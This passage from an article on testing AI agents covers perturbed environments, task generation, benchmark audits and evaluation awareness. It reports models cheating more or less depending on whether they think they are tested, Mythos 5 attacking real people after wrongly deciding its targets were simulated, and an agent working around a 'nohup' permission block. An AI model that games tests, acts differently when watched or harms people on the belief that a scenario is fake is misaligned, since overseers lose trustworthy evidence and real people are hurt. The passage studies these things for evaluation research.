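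The agents usually ran into the change, using the affected file or tool in between 91% and 99% of runs on the changed tasks. Telling the agent what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered an average of 72% of the lost success on Endless Terminals. But agents often noticed a problem without finding a way around it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 found a way around it in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47%. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped too early. In one run on the log files, it noticed that counts of zero were suspicious, but repeated the same kind of search and reported the zeros anyway.

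### A handicapped model as a mutant

The same study contains something like a mutation test. Singh and colleagues ran three models on Endless Terminals with different amounts of reasoning between commands. A model with little reasoning is the same agent with a known handicap, so a useful test environment should widen the difference between the versions.

| Model | Settings compared | Difference on original tasks | Difference on changed tasks |
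|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | high and low | 9.1 points | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | high and low | 9.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Kimi-2.6 | high and none | 8.8 points | 5.3 points |

For GPT-5.4-mini, detecting the handicap with 80% power would take about 192 independent runs per setting on the original tasks, but only about 103 on the changed ones. For Kimi-2.6, the changed tasks made detection harder. Three models are too few for a general conclusion, and the handicap, reduced reasoning, is much cruder than most faults a developer would want to find.

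Changed tasks can also help in training. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on the original versions of the test tasks but only from 7% to 11% on the changed versions. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones raised the success rate on the changed versions to 28%, with almost no loss on the original versions.

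### Generating tasks at a chosen difficulty

Other systems write whole tasks instead of altering existing ones. Asking a language model for a hard task doesn't work well. *AutoGym* (2026) notes that tasks written in a single pass often have complicated wording but are easy for a model of similar ability to solve.

One way to make tasks harder is to require more different tools and more tool calls, as *Agent-World* (2026) does. Its tasks take over 20 rounds of interaction on average. These counts give a numerical scale of difficulty, but a long task can still consist of easy steps. *RLVE* (2025) instead measures the model's performance and shifts the range of difficulty as the model improves, much as automatic domain randomization widens its ranges. Models trained this way did better on 50 unfamiliar environments than models trained with a fixed range.

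Effort is a finer measure than success alone. For each Terminal-Bench 3 task that some agent passed, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the fewest tokens (short pieces of text) that any agent had written in a successful run. The median was 24,829 for tasks that agents seldom passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed often. A tester could use this measure when a model still passes every run but has to write more to do so.

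A generated task also needs evidence that it can be solved, usually a working solution. In *Agent-World*, a language model writes one program that solves the task and another that checks answers. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) combines the two in a single program, which carries out the task on a copy of a website and then supplies the conditions for grading. Here too, one misunderstanding could affect both the solution and the grader.

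Some tasks avoid this by starting from the answer. An environment in *RLVE* picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result, so the original function is a correct answer. Few practical tasks can be built this way. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) points out that good problems in mathematics and programming are hard to write but easy to check, while in healthcare or creative writing the hard part is checking.

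When there is no reference solution, another agent can check the environment by trying the task. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) gives a checking model only the tools it needs, describes them in the right order and removes the login step. It discards the environment if the model still can't reach the goal. Passing shows that the instructions contain enough information, but an agent without this help might face a much harder task. *AutoEnv* (2025) runs two different models in each generated environment to check that rewards depend on skill rather than chance. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, has two people complete every task from start to finish. This is probably the most convincing check, though surely also one of the slowest.

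If changes can be ordered by strictness, it may be enough to check that the task can still be solved under the strictest one. *Permission Denied* replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy and, if that fails, tries to write a new one that complies. If each stricter policy only adds rules, a solution that works under the strictest one works under all of them.

### How many benchmark tasks are broken?

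Published benchmarks contain many faulty tasks despite such checks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety and alignment. It was generally higher for tasks with complicated environments or grading, which agent tasks tend to have.

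Audits of failures give different rates because they count different things. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken, for instance because a website now required visitors to prove they were human.

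The Terminal-Bench 3 audit is the most relevant to a search for hard environments, because Lue Chee Lip and colleagues concentrated on the 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution works, and the audit found no other defect | 78 |
| No adequate record of a working solution | 21 |
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
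| Passable only by exploiting the grader | 4 |

So 26 tasks, or 21%, had an identified defect, and another 21 might be impossible. Even the 78 are not all secure, since 53 rely on a single run of the author's solution. A success rate can't distinguish these cases. In one task, all 18 runs broke down before the agent had done any real work, but the resulting score of 0% looks the same as a 0% on a difficult task.

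Looking for hard environments makes the problem worse. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changed environments are broken, and the agent fails in 10% of the others even though they are solvable. The agent then fails in 50 broken environments and 95 solvable ones, so about a third of its failures come from broken environments.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026) lists some warning signs of a faulty task. One is that success swings widely after a tiny change, such as a different version of a software package. Another is that many agents arrive at the same wrong answer. Both signs would also appear in a successful AGNI task, where a small change is meant to cause a large drop and the log files lead agents towards the same false zeros. A tester can use the signs to decide where to look, but needs a working solution to settle whether the task is fair.

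The second of the four requirements for a valid test is that the task is still the intended one, and a working solution doesn't prove this. In one AGNI task, the changed environment blocks the agent from starting a server with *nohup* and reports "Operation not permitted". The successful agent starts the server another way. A cautious agent might reasonably take the message as a ban and stop, which AGNI would count as a failure to adapt. If the block were a real security rule, stopping would be the better behaviour. A fair test would have to make clear whether the agent may work around the block.

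### Agents that suspect a test

Unlike a CartPole agent, a language model can suspect that it is being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering this possibility may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the test is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, even if every detail of the environment could occur there.

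A boundary search compares two environments, so an agent's suspicion that it is being tested may cancel out if it affects both equally. But a strange change can look like a test, and part of the resulting drop in success would then come from suspicion rather than from difficulty with the change.

A tester can check whether suspicion of being tested changes an agent's behaviour by adding an explicit cue and comparing the results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with two of Anthropic's models in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. Detecting a difference as large as Fable 5.2's takes about 41 runs with the line and 41 without. Confirming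 a true difference of 4 points would take about 2,500 of each, so a small experiment can't rule out a modest effect on Fable 5.1. The results come from a single environment, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

The cue can matter less than what the model thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose changed its success substantially, in opposite directions. In the *nohup* task, an agent might stop only because it thinks it is being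 tested for obedience.

Developers also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show what the model would have done without that awareness, or even whether the awareness made its behaviour better or worse.

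Discarding every failure in which the agent suspected a test would be a mistake, because the agent can be wrong. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

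Attempts to make tests more realistic mostly concern whether the situation could occur. *EnvScaler* tells the model that writes its tasks to make them reflect a plausible real-world scenario, but this doesn't show that the resulting tasks are realistic. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate the plausibility of each of their changes from 1 to 5. It gave 72% at least a 4, meaning a recognisable change in real systems, and rated 3% as contrived. The same model had designed the changes, so people who maintain such systems might be stricter. The ratings also don't measure whether an agent would suspect it was being tested.

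Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, measures the problem more directly, but it requires records of real use that most testers don't have. A tester without them could run the original and the changed environment with and without a line announcing a test. If success drops by the same amount between the two environments either way, suspicion is a less likely explanation for the drop. This requires four sets of runs instead of two, and more runs in each set to compare the drops precisely. It also works poorly for a model that suspects a test in 96% of cases, because such a model usually suspects one even without the announcement.
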